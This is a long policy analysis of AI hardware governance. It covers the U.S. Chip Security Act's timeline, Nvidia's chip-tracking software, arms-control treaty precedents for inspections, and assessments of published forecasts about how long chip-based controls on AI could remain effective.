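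The August forecasts changed by a year or more within three months, so nobody should treat September 2027 or any other date as the point after which hardware governance is useless. Another report could change the forecasts by as much again, and could shift them to later dates if the acceleration at Anthropic turned out to be temporary or to come mostly from other causes.

The forecasts suggest a serious possibility that dangerous capabilities will arrive before new chips could carry a governance mechanism. Such chips are estimated to need at least 3.7 years to cover seven eighths of computing power, and most forecasts of automated AI research fall within that time. Even if one rejects the November revision and uses Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 for an automated coder, the chips would probably arrive after that.

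The short forecasts don't justify abandoning the slower work. A government that gave half its weight to the November inputs and half to a capability more than ten years away would estimate about a 64% chance of being ready. Almost all of that chance comes from cases where the short forecasts are wrong. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events take longer. For hardware governance, that means arranging inspections and a chip registry in the next year while engineers start on mechanisms that may not be ready until the 2030s.

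## How quickly laws and inspection regimes have been put in place

Inspections and a chip registry might take less than a year to set up once governments agree to them, but reaching that agreement can take longer than the setup. An American bill on chip tracking has been in Congress for almost 19 months. Among the main arms-control treaties since the 1950s, those that led to inspections took between two and 17 years to reach the first one, and others never led to any.

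### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. *Chip Security Act*, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Commerce would also have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing and to change how smuggled chips function. It would then have had two years to require any it found appropriate.

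Members of the House introduced a companion bill a week later, and its terms soon became more lenient. A July 2025 draft in House files added on-site audits and companies' own certifications to the list of acceptable mechanisms. By the end of August, an amendment submitted to the House doubled the deadline to a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026. Asianet Newsable reports that lawmakers were responding partly to a congressional report that found DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. The vote was unanimous, according to Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*. The bill then remained pending for another eight months.

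On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach this chip bill and two others to the annual defence bill, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that President Trump will have to accept almost anything in this one because he wants the military spending.

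The act was not yet law in early December, and congressional leaders had not released the final text. Eastland's sources told her that the three bills had changed very little. If so, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, is probably a good guide to the deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | If Trump signs in December 2026 |
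|---|---|---|
| Commerce tells Congress which mechanisms it will propose | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to 2 years after the assessment | December 2030 |

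On this timetable, the first binding requirement would come 31 months after Cotton introduced the bill, with 19 months spent in Congress and 12 at the Commerce Department.

Federal agencies can take years to write the rules a new law requires. In December 2022, Congress banned federal agencies from buying certain Chinese semiconductors. The government published its proposed rule in February 2026, more than three years later, according to The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*, though Congress had given the ban five years to take effect. The previous defence bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, is a more recent example. It allowed 450 days for new rules on American investment abroad, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026), so a year for chip tracking is fairly quick by comparison.

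### What the act would require

The June text requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. A timed location check would qualify, but so would periodic audits of a data centre or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips. Commerce could therefore carry out the act without changing any chip. The text does not direct it to require kill switches, mechanisms that stop chips from working outside a permitted area, or location checks that need new hardware. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too heavily, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and meeting other conditions.

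The requirement applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips already installed abroad would not be covered until they moved, and chips that stay in the United States would never be covered. This scope is reasonable for a law against smuggling, but it leaves out most of the world's AI computing power.

The Chip Security Act serves only the first of the four goals for hardware governance. The 2025 bill would have required Commerce to examine "workload verification methods", which a limit on training would need, but the June text omits them. Both versions let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty.

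Rehman, who says she has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make visits at short notice. A pending criminal case supports her objection. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that American prosecutors allege smugglers used replica servers to fool inspections, and that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If the allegations are true, a yearly audit could miss an entire operation.

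She also points out that the committee's version says Commerce "may" require stronger mechanisms, where the earlier text said "shall". The December 2030 date in the table therefore limits a power that Commerce might never use.

The other two bills deal with chip supply. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version with a permanent ban. The act also has provisions against Chinese companies using such chips remotely in other countries. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, had called remote access a "path of least resistance" around controls on shipments. The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking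 equipment, then impose controls on foreign companies directly. Its sponsors have already softened one part to let companies such as ASML still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

A simpler measure, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, has also made progress. It would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Commerce would have 120 days to open a secure website for tips. That is a third of the time the June text allows for location checks, and setting up the site doesn't depend on a chip company's cooperation.

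### How much of the delay was technical

In May 2025, Nvidia publicly maintained that it couldn't track its chips after selling them, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*. In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". By then Nvidia had presented Fleet Intelligence, software that can show which country a chip is in.

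Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do what the bill required. Foster admitted that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence.

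Verifying chip locations was never expected to cost much. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, published in 2025, cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that a firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that the scheme would need 100 to 500 servers at known locations, each costing about $25,000 a year. The servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year, about as much as Nvidia's data-centre business took in every 15 minutes in its latest quarter.

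The institute thought a systematic rollout could take as little as six months. Critics of the 180-day deadline replied that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. James Petrie, who led the flexHEG report, answered that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key.

Fleet Intelligence allows a rough check of these claims. Nvidia presented it in December 2025, seven months after Cotton introduced his bill, and released it to all customers in May 2026. If Congress had passed the original bill the day he introduced it, the deadline would have fallen in early November 2025, a month before the presentation and six months before the release. That would have been tight, though a legal duty would probably have made Nvidia work faster. If the one-year deadline starts running in December 2026, it will expire in December 2027, 19 months after the release. For this mechanism, engineering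 explains at most a year of the 31 months between the bill's introduction and that later deadline, with the rest due to politics.

The government was also divided, with Commerce approving chip sales to China while Congress debated how to keep chips out. Lau and colleagues cite licensing records that show approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Past attempts to tighten controls stalled partly because of the White House's alliance with Nvidia and other technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Industry groups argue that mandatory tracking would drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers, which is a serious objection to the policy but not a claim that the technology doesn't work.

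The conclusion applies only to checks against smugglers, because chips that could resist a state would still need years of engineering.

### What Nvidia's software leaves out

Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that the customer installs on its own servers. The program sends data such as temperature, power use and location to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program can also prove cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware is genuine. The article lists no such proof for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

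Nvidia says the software cannot switch a chip off. When the software was still voluntary, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to join. The new requirement closes part of that gap for neoclouds. A shell company that buys through a reseller is a harder case, because it may never deal with Nvidia. If its chips send no data, nobody can learn anything from that unless they know which chips should be reporting.

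The program also covers few chips. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000, equivalent to about 2% of the 5.9 million Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties for customers who refuse, and Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement begins. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

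Nvidia's software records each chip's location, which doesn't show who is using it. It also records how heavily each chip is used and how much data passes between machines, which can help to recognise a training run. But Nvidia built the tool to help operators run their data centres, so a government using it to verify training would be relying on data from a program that the operator controls.

Foster plans a bill for next year that would go further, requiring every advanced processor to verify a licence before coming online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). CNAS proposed much the same requirement in January 2024. If the new bill took as long in Congress as the Chip Security Act and gave Commerce as much time to implement it, the requirement would begin in the second half of 2029.

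### Quick orders and quick reversals

Presidents and departments can act much faster than Congress. Executive Order 14110 gave Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports on large training runs. Commerce issued its rule on remote access to chips abroad in November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

A new administration can cancel the previous one's orders. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 less than 15 months after President Biden signed it. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework, according to JD Supra (2025), but two days before that deadline Commerce announced that it would withdraw the framework. The AI Overwatch Act is partly meant to prevent such reversals. It would give Congress a say when an administration changes the export rules, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

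Bills can also fail at the last moment. The GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could, failed in late 2025 after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to strip it from the defence bill. The Chip Security Act has just survived the same stage, when the House and Senate reconcile their versions and the administration usually asks for final changes.

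A regime that depends on an executive order might therefore start within months and end within two years. Such an order may be enough for a reporting rule, because companies can fairly easily resume reporting if the rule returns. But it is a poor basis for new hardware, because a chipmaker that expects the rule to disappear has little reason to spend years designing a chip around it.

### From first talks to first inspections

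An agreement with China has to go through more stages than a domestic law. Governments negotiate a text and ratify it so that it enters into force, and inspections have to be prepared. The table below gives dates for seven arms-control regimes.

| Regime | Talks begin | Signature | In force | First inspections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | October 1956 | July 1957 | About 1962 | 8–9 years |
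| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1972 | 6.5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 17 years |
| INF Treaty, on medium-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6.6 years |
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | March 1995 | 12.7 years |
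| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | None | Almost 33 years so far |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | April 2011 | 1.9 years |

The totals depend on which event is chosen as the start. The IAEA row starts with President Eisenhower's speech proposing the agency, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty row with the first American draft. The treaty's inspections are dated from its first safeguards agreement, with Finland.

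Among the regimes that got as far as inspections, negotiation was the longest stage for all but the IAEA. Much of that time passed without progress on inspections. The Soviet Union left the INF talks in November 1983, and the two sides didn't resume them until March 1985. Moscow also resisted intrusive inspections for decades, then accepted them within a couple of years under Mikhail Gorbachev. Once both leaders wanted the treaty, the first inspection came little more than half a year after signature.

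Ratification can also take years, for reasons unrelated to the weapons. The Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing START I, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries. The treaty couldn't take effect until all four had accepted it and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Technical preparation delayed inspections most when it started late. The IAEA existed for about five years before it inspected anything, because it first had to write its safeguards rules and find states willing to accept them. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed at least 65 ratifications to enter into force, and its preparatory commission used the four-year wait to train inspectors and write procedures. Inspections started about a month after the convention took effect.

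An international group of experts started designing a seismic network in 1976, 18 years before negotiations on the nuclear test ban treaty opened, and tested data exchange in several worldwide trials. The treaty has never entered into force, and the United States and China are among the countries that haven't ratified it. The monitoring stations are nevertheless operating, and they detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

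New START was the quickest because the two governments already had inspectors, procedures and 15 years of experience from START I. A second AI agreement might be just as quick, but the first would lack that advantage.

### How well the comparisons fit AI chips

The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. The missiles were large and belonged to governments, and because the treaty banned the whole class, any missile of that class found later was a violation. An AI agreement would cover millions of chips that mostly belong to companies, and most of them would stay in legal use. Counting chips in declared data centres is the part of such an agreement that would most resemble the INF Treaty, and it would need just as little new technology.

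The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for inspecting private business. Its inspectors visit commercial plants that make chemicals with ordinary uses, and companies may cover up equipment that would reveal trade secrets. Inspectors who suspect a violation can still take samples, because chemical reactions leave traces. Chips keep no record of past computations unless someone logs them, so AI inspectors would need recording devices in place before the work began.

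The IAEA accounts for nuclear material as it moves between facilities, much as a chip registry would account for chips. But its inspectors had the advantage of starting when there were few reactors. Inspectors of AI chips would start with many millions of chips, though most are in large data centres.

The test ban is the least useful guide to detection. States can monitor one another's underground explosions without permission because the shaking reaches other countries, but no comparable signal reveals from outside what a data centre is training.

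The greatest difference is how quickly the subject of the agreement changes. If AI computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow about 300-fold in the six years that the INF negotiations took. Growth will probably slow, but negotiations that long would still produce rules for chips and training methods no longer in use. A workable treaty would have to leave the technical details to a body that could revise them, and each government would have to trust that body.

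New START and the INF Treaty are therefore reasonable guides to how quickly two willing governments could begin counting chips. None of these totals alone allows enough time for a treaty that limits what the chips compute, because the tools for checking computation don't yet exist. Putting new chips into most of the stock is estimated to take 3.7 to 6.2 years. If engineers waited for an INF-length process of 6.6 years to finish, the total would be 10.3 to 12.8 years. If both happened at the same time, they would take about 6.6 years, because diplomacy would take longer than replacing the chips.

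### Do crises speed things up?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a crisis leading to quick agreements. Within eight months, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link, and within ten they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. They had been discussing a full ban since 1958 but disagreed about how many inspections it would need. They finished quickly by leaving out underground tests, which were hard to verify, and the treaty included no inspections.

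International inspectors arrived in Syria on 1 October 2013, 41 days after a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people or more. Syria had agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention after the United States threatened military strikes. The inspectors could come so quickly because the convention, its inspection organisation and the trained staff had existed for 16 years. They had to rely on Syria's own declaration of its stocks, which turned out to be incomplete.

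A crisis did much less to speed up action when the tools did not already exist. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites it declared to the IAEA. Governments took until 1997 to agree on the standard text that gives inspectors wider access, and each country then had to accept it separately.

The events of autumn 2026 follow the same pattern. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, of working for Chinese intelligence. It also reported that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, which is under investigation over alleged chip smuggling, denies wrongdoing. Commerce issued its remote-access rule 18 days after the report, Nvidia announced its tracking requirement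 after 32 days, and Scott cleared the three bills after 35.

A year earlier, with no such scandal, Nvidia's lobbyists had defeated the GAIN AI Act. The scandal probably made the difference, but Democrats also won both houses of Congress on 3 November, partly by campaigning against the AI industry. Their win made it politically harder for the White House to resist the bills.

The scandal helped the bills advance but apparently had little effect on their contents, which barely changed in the final weeks. Lawmakers were in a hurry and advanced the draft they had, an anti-smuggling law with a one-year deadline. They might also have considered a bill on verifying training runs if one had been ready. Preparing drafts and tools early is therefore useful even to someone who expects no agreement until after a disaster. However, a disaster caused by AI might come from the model that a halt was supposed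 to prevent.

### The treaties that never produced inspections

A list of working treaties makes inspection regimes look quicker and more likely than they are. Several well-known proposals belong beside it:

- In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it.
- The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without an inspection regime. Governments began negotiating one in 1995, and the United States rejected the draft in 2001.
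- In 1993, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end production of material for nuclear weapons. Negotiations have still not begun in earnest.

For the six regimes in the table that reached inspections, the median time is about 7.5 years. Adding the three proposals above and the test ban as cases that have taken longer than any of the six raises the median to about 15 years, halfway between START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Including forgotten proposals would raise it further. Ten hand-picked cases can't support a precise estimate, but adding the four slower cases roughly doubles the median, which is a large enough difference to matter.

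If governments were as determined as Scher and Thiergart assume, the successful treaties would be the right comparison, though they may overstate the time needed, since few of their negotiators thought they had only a few years. An estimate of how long it will take from today, when governments show no sign of such determination, should also include the failures.

The same bias affects the American evidence. The Chip Security Act is easy to study because it got so far. Nineteen months is a fair estimate of how long it takes to pass a bill with support in both parties, a well-defined foreign target and a well-timed scandal, but most bills have none of these advantages.

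### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but they have not started negotiating an agreement on chips, so they have yet to reach the first column of the timetable above. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that Washington had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The incident channel resembles the 1963 communications link more than the talks that led to the INF Treaty, because it lets each side explain an accident but does not let either side inspect anything.

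Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it is a promise to "self-police" through internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, but the auditors could still learn things a later inspectorate would need to know, such as how to examine an AI developer without exposing its trade secrets.

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter calls for tools to verify what AI developers are doing. These tools can be developed without a treaty, and test-ban experts did the equivalent work long before any government was ready to sign. If engineers in the United States and China started now and showed each other their designs, a later agreement could send out inspectors a month after it took effect, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, instead of waiting five years, as the IAEA did.

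## Dated judgements about the window, and how they have fared

Only a few people have said publicly how long the window for hardware governance will stay open, and none of their deadlines has passed. But some of the assumptions behind those deadlines can already be tested, and a few have proved wrong.

### "A decade or two"

In their introduction to *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an episode of a podcast by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2023) estimated that it would take "a decade or two" before a home computer could do training that needed a specialised supercomputer at the time. Heim and the host, Rob Wiblin, used other figures in the conversation, though the estimate is easily mistaken for Heim's.

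| Who | Estimate in June 2023 | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | A decade or two | Training at home that then needed a supercomputer |
| Wiblin | About 10 years | Training really dangerous models at home |
| Wiblin, later | 5 or 10 years | How long governments can restrict access to the most demanding training |
| Heim | 7–8 years | Training GPT-4 for $100,000, if trends continue |

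Only Heim's figure is based on a calculation. He assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million, that better algorithms halved the computation needed each year, and that the computation a dollar buys doubled every two years. The cost then falls by a factor of 2 × √2, or 2.83, each year, so a thousandfold reduction takes ln(1000) / ln(2.83) = 6.6 years. Heim, working it out aloud, said seven to eight years.

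He then said it probably wouldn't happen that fast, because new algorithms might get harder to find, the rate of progress he had used came from image recognition, and the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He also pointed out that the memory on AI chips was growing more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that such obstacles don't cause much delay when costs fall exponentially. One that made training four times as expensive would add only a year or two. He was more interested in GPT-4's successors, which he thought might each cost ten times as much as the one before.

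Later measurements mostly suggest that Heim's rate was too low. The next table repeats his calculation with two of the rates for language models given earlier. It also adds a model two generations beyond GPT-4, as Wiblin counts generations, which would have cost 100 times as much in 2023.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | GPT-4 for $100,000 | The larger model for $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
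| 2-fold (Heim) | Early 2030 | Mid-2034 |
| 3-fold | Spring 2028 | Mid-2031 |
| 6-fold | September 2026 | Late 2028 |

DeepSeek's accounts allow a rough check. Heim guessed that the final training run might have made up less than half of GPT-4's cost, perhaps $50 million. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final run of a stronger model, released 21 months after GPT-4. That is about an eightfold reduction, compared with sixfold at Heim's rate and twelvefold at the 3-fold rate. One company's figure isn't conclusive, but it suggests that costs have fallen at least as fast as Heim's calculation implied, despite his doubts. Secrecy also gave less protection than he expected, since DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

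Faster progress doesn't necessarily close the window sooner. The deadline depends on what the first dangerous model costs to train, and that cost is an assumption in the calculation. Nobody now thinks that cheap copies of GPT-4 would end compute governance, since anyone can already download better models.

### Heim's reasons for a longer window

Heim was more hopeful than Wiblin because he had a different goal in mind. He relied on the argument from relative capability, hoping that defenders could keep using better models than attackers. Heim noted that the computation used for the largest models was doubling every six months, faster than algorithms were improving. He thought this could provide extra time and mentioned 10, 20 and 30 years without settling on one.

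A regime meant to keep defenders ahead could therefore still be useful long after a small business could train a former frontier model. It would fail if attack were much easier than defence, however good the defenders' models were. Wiblin imagined AI systems constantly watching the internet for attacks and fighting them faster than people could follow, a prospect neither he nor Heim found reassuring.

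Heim also warned that the mechanism itself might stop working, a danger that most of the other estimates leave out. Nvidia once limited how well some of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The cards recognised mining from its memory use, but people eventually got around the limit. AI training would be harder to recognise because it varies much more. Heim's rule of thumb was that "everything eventually gets broken", and that the question is how much it costs to break. If a mechanism takes five years to install and attackers defeat it two years later, it provides two years of governance, even if chips remain easy to find for another twenty. Designers can extend that period with updates unless the flaw is in the silicon.

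In 2023 Heim thought that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for several months of training. That estimate is out of date because 1,000 chips is no longer a remarkable number. The smuggler in the Malaysian case had 2,400. A regulator who had set a register's cut-off at 1,000 chips would have had to raise it or monitor many more owners.

### Suppliers, and chips that take too long

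In December 2022, Siméon Campos gave a 60% chance, in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022), that the supply of computing power would still be centralised if AGI arrived before 2030. If it arrived later, he was 90% confident that there would be more suppliers with over 1% of the market. He therefore thought that governance through chip companies was more promising if AGI came before 2030.

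A reader objected that hardware changes take too long for the earlier case, partly because new chips need several years to make up most of the world's computing power. Campos agreed but replied that governments could monitor large training runs without such changes.

Four years later, both were partly right. A mechanism that needs new chips is unlikely to be widespread by 2030, while inspections and reporting still could be. But the reader was too pessimistic about how fast new chips spread. At the current growth rate, they would make up more than half of all computing power within about nine months. Most of the delay comes from development and politics, which governments can do more about.

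Campos's supply forecast can't be scored until AGI arrives, but the supply of AI chips is still concentrated. His 1% test matters less than it seems to, because a government can lose its monopoly over suppliers long before it loses most of its influence over them. Huawei probably passes the test already, although it makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### "Several years", and why Barnett gives no date

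In January 2024, CNAS wrote that the need for highly effective controls "could become acute in several years" if AI capabilities and the resulting security risks kept growing as they had in 2022 and 2023. This judgement concerns when governments will need hardware governance mechanisms, not when it will be too late to build them. CNAS also recommended that the White House set up a working group, led by the government's standards agency, to get these mechanisms into all export-controlled data-centre chips.

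The judgement is hard to score because "several years" has no agreed meaning, but it has held up reasonably well. OpenAI classed a model as a critical cyber risk two years and eight months after CNAS published its report. If the Chip Security Act becomes law this month, its first requirement will apply almost four years after the report, and companies could meet it without the hardened chips that CNAS wanted.

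In April 2026, Ansari made the most pessimistic comparison of lead time and window. He took five and a half to eight years as the time needed for the least mature mechanisms, and judged this to be "on the same order" as the time for which chip manufacturing would stay concentrated. Starting then, the mechanisms would be ready between late 2031 and early 2034, with almost no room for delay. But Ansari didn't estimate the window separately, and a window of four years or twelve would arguably still be of the same order as the lead time. The mechanisms could therefore be ready anywhere from six and a half years before the window closes to four years after. His comparison supports starting soon, but it can't show whether the mechanisms would be ready in time.

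Barnett declines to name a date, because he thinks nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance, but he makes two rough judgements about how long controls could work. He thinks a limit on AI training probably wouldn't restrain progress for more than a few months unless governments also restricted research. But they may be able to monitor chip factories for a long time, because he doesn't expect a way of making AI chips without huge factories any time soon. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

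### Comparing like with like

These judgements seem to range from a few months to several decades, but the range is much narrower among those that share an explanation of what closes the window.

| What closes the window | Goal most affected | Range of judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing spreads | Rules that the US and its allies impose through chipmakers | Around the early 2030s (Ansari, by implication) to decades, if it takes a new manufacturing method (Barnett) |
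| Training becomes cheap | A halt, or keeping dangerous models from small groups | A few months without limits on research (Barnett) to two decades (Wiblin and Harris) |
| A dangerous model arrives | A halt, or a treaty with the same aim | "Several years" from 2024 (CNAS) to around 2050 (the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, for AGI) |
| Attackers defeat the mechanism | Any regime that relies on it | No date given (Heim) |

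The first row has the least disagreement about the next few years. None of these writers expects the United States and its allies to lose control of advanced chipmaking before 2030, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese versions of the most advanced machines are unlikely before then. They differ about the 2030s. The Council on Foreign Relations, which considers it virtually impossible for Huawei to close the gap, would presumably expect a longer window than Ansari.

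Grouping the judgements explains much less of the disagreement in the second row. Wiblin's estimate of five years and the introduction's estimate of two decades come from the same conversation and concern much the same event. They differ by a factor of four because nobody had a reliable rate of algorithmic progress or knew how large the first dangerous model would be. Researchers have since measured the rate several times, but their estimates still range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In the third row, people disagree about the future of AI itself, and knowing more about chips wouldn't resolve that.

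Whether a halt is possible depends on what the second and third rows cover, so the deadline for a halt is the most uncertain. Someone who only wants to stop smuggling can ignore most of this disagreement.

### One forecaster's probabilities

The most detailed policy forecasts come from the blog Forecasting AI Futures. Its post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives probabilities for several ways governments might adopt hardware-enabled mechanisms, and counts its lead times from early 2026.

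| Event | Probability | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US enacts location verification for exported chips before 2028 | 50% | Cleared for inclusion in the defence bill, not yet law |
| EU adopts hardware requirements before 2029 | 25% | The AI Act still relies on developers' own figures |
| Allies coordinate on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware by 2030 | 35% | No announced agreement |
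| US and China sign an AI treaty that involves such mechanisms by 2030 | 15% | Talking about AI, not negotiating about chips |

The blogger calls the predictions largely intuitive, admits they feel unreliable, and invites readers to bet against them on a prediction market. The blogger also publishes the reasoning, so readers can find the weak points, which they can't do with most of the other judgements.

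The first forecast combines four routes. The blogger gave the Chip Security Act a 10% chance of passing by itself and a similar act a 5% chance if it didn't. A location requirement in the annual defence bill had a 20% chance, as did an executive order if Congress passed nothing. If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.55,

which leaves a 45% chance that at least one succeeds. The blogger thought this felt a bit low and raised it to 50%.

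The routes through Congress aren't independent, since lobbying that defeats a separate bill can also keep it out of the defence bill. The total, including an executive order, would be 36% if these routes overlapped completely, so that the smaller chances added nothing to the defence bill's 20%, and 48% if they never overlapped. The final 50% is therefore slightly higher than the four inputs can justify.

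The 20% estimate for the defence bill was probably too low, because Congress passes one every year and so had at least two opportunities before 2028. Two independent 20% chances combine to 36%, which would bring the total with the other routes to about 56%. The blogger identified the defence bill as a likely route, and the Chip Security Act has taken it. The Megaspeed scandal and the election, which helped the Act advance, would have been hard to foresee.

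Even if the bill becomes law this month, it may be unclear whether the forecast came true, because the June text accepts alternatives to location verification. A strict judge could wait to see whether Commerce's rule requires it. The proposed rule is due around September 2027, so a delay of a few months could mean the answer comes after the forecast's deadline.

The result will also be weak evidence of the blogger's skill, which would take dozens of such predictions to judge. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The 20% forecast for the defence bill would score 0.64 if the bill passed with the requirement. That is worse than the 0.25 a 50% forecast always scores, but events with a 20% chance do happen one time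 in five.

### The European and international forecasts

The European forecast includes minimal measures, such as a compulsory firmware update. The blogger expected a proposal before 2028 and thought that amending the AI Act would normally take between six months and three years. A three-year process would have had to start by the end of 2025 to meet the deadline at the end of 2028, but a six-month one could start as late as mid-2028. The 25% chance therefore depends on Europe acting fairly quickly, probably after an incident, and on industry failing to stop it.

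For the treaty, the blogger began with a 19% forecast from Metaculus, then checked it by putting the chance of AGI by 2030 at 60%, and the chance of a treaty at 10% with AGI and 30% without it. This gives

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%.

The blogger thinks most such treaties would involve hardware mechanisms, and so gives a 15% chance of one that does. But about 10 of those 15 percentage points are for non-binding agreements, which might only promise to develop the mechanisms together. That leaves roughly a 5% chance of a binding treaty, which would still have to be carried out. Raising the chance of AGI by 2030 to 90% after the November forecasts, while keeping the blogger's other assumptions, would lower the chance of any treaty from 18% to 12%.

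Two of the blogger's other estimates are hard to reconcile with the 15% forecast for a treaty. The blogger gives tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware a 50% chance of being on sale before 2030, and gives a treaty about a 30% chance if tamper-evident mechanisms are available by 2029. If those two conditions are nearly the same, multiplying the estimates gives 15%, which is the entire treaty forecast. That leaves no probability for a treaty signed before the hardware exists, though the blogger says a treaty might come first and call for the hardware's development. The contradiction disappears if the hardware is much less likely to be ready by the start of 2029 than by the end of that year, but the post doesn't say so.

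The forecast of allied coordination would be the most useful for preparing a treaty, because the allies could put mechanisms into nearly all advanced chips before China agreed to anything. It is also the hardest to check, because American officials might ask Taiwan and the Netherlands to support a standard without announcing it, and a vague joint statement might count as coordination. The MATCH Act wouldn't count, since it doesn't add security features to chips.

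### How much independent evidence there is

The six main sources in this section are a podcast, a forum post, a think tank report, two academic papers and a blog post. They draw on some of the same material. Ansari and the blogger both base their lead times on CNAS, but Ansari uses 18 months to four years for development, while the blogger uses four to eight years for fully tamper-proof chips. The blogger also treats Dean's 1.65-fold growth in chip production as the growth in total computing power, which Dean expected to be much faster.

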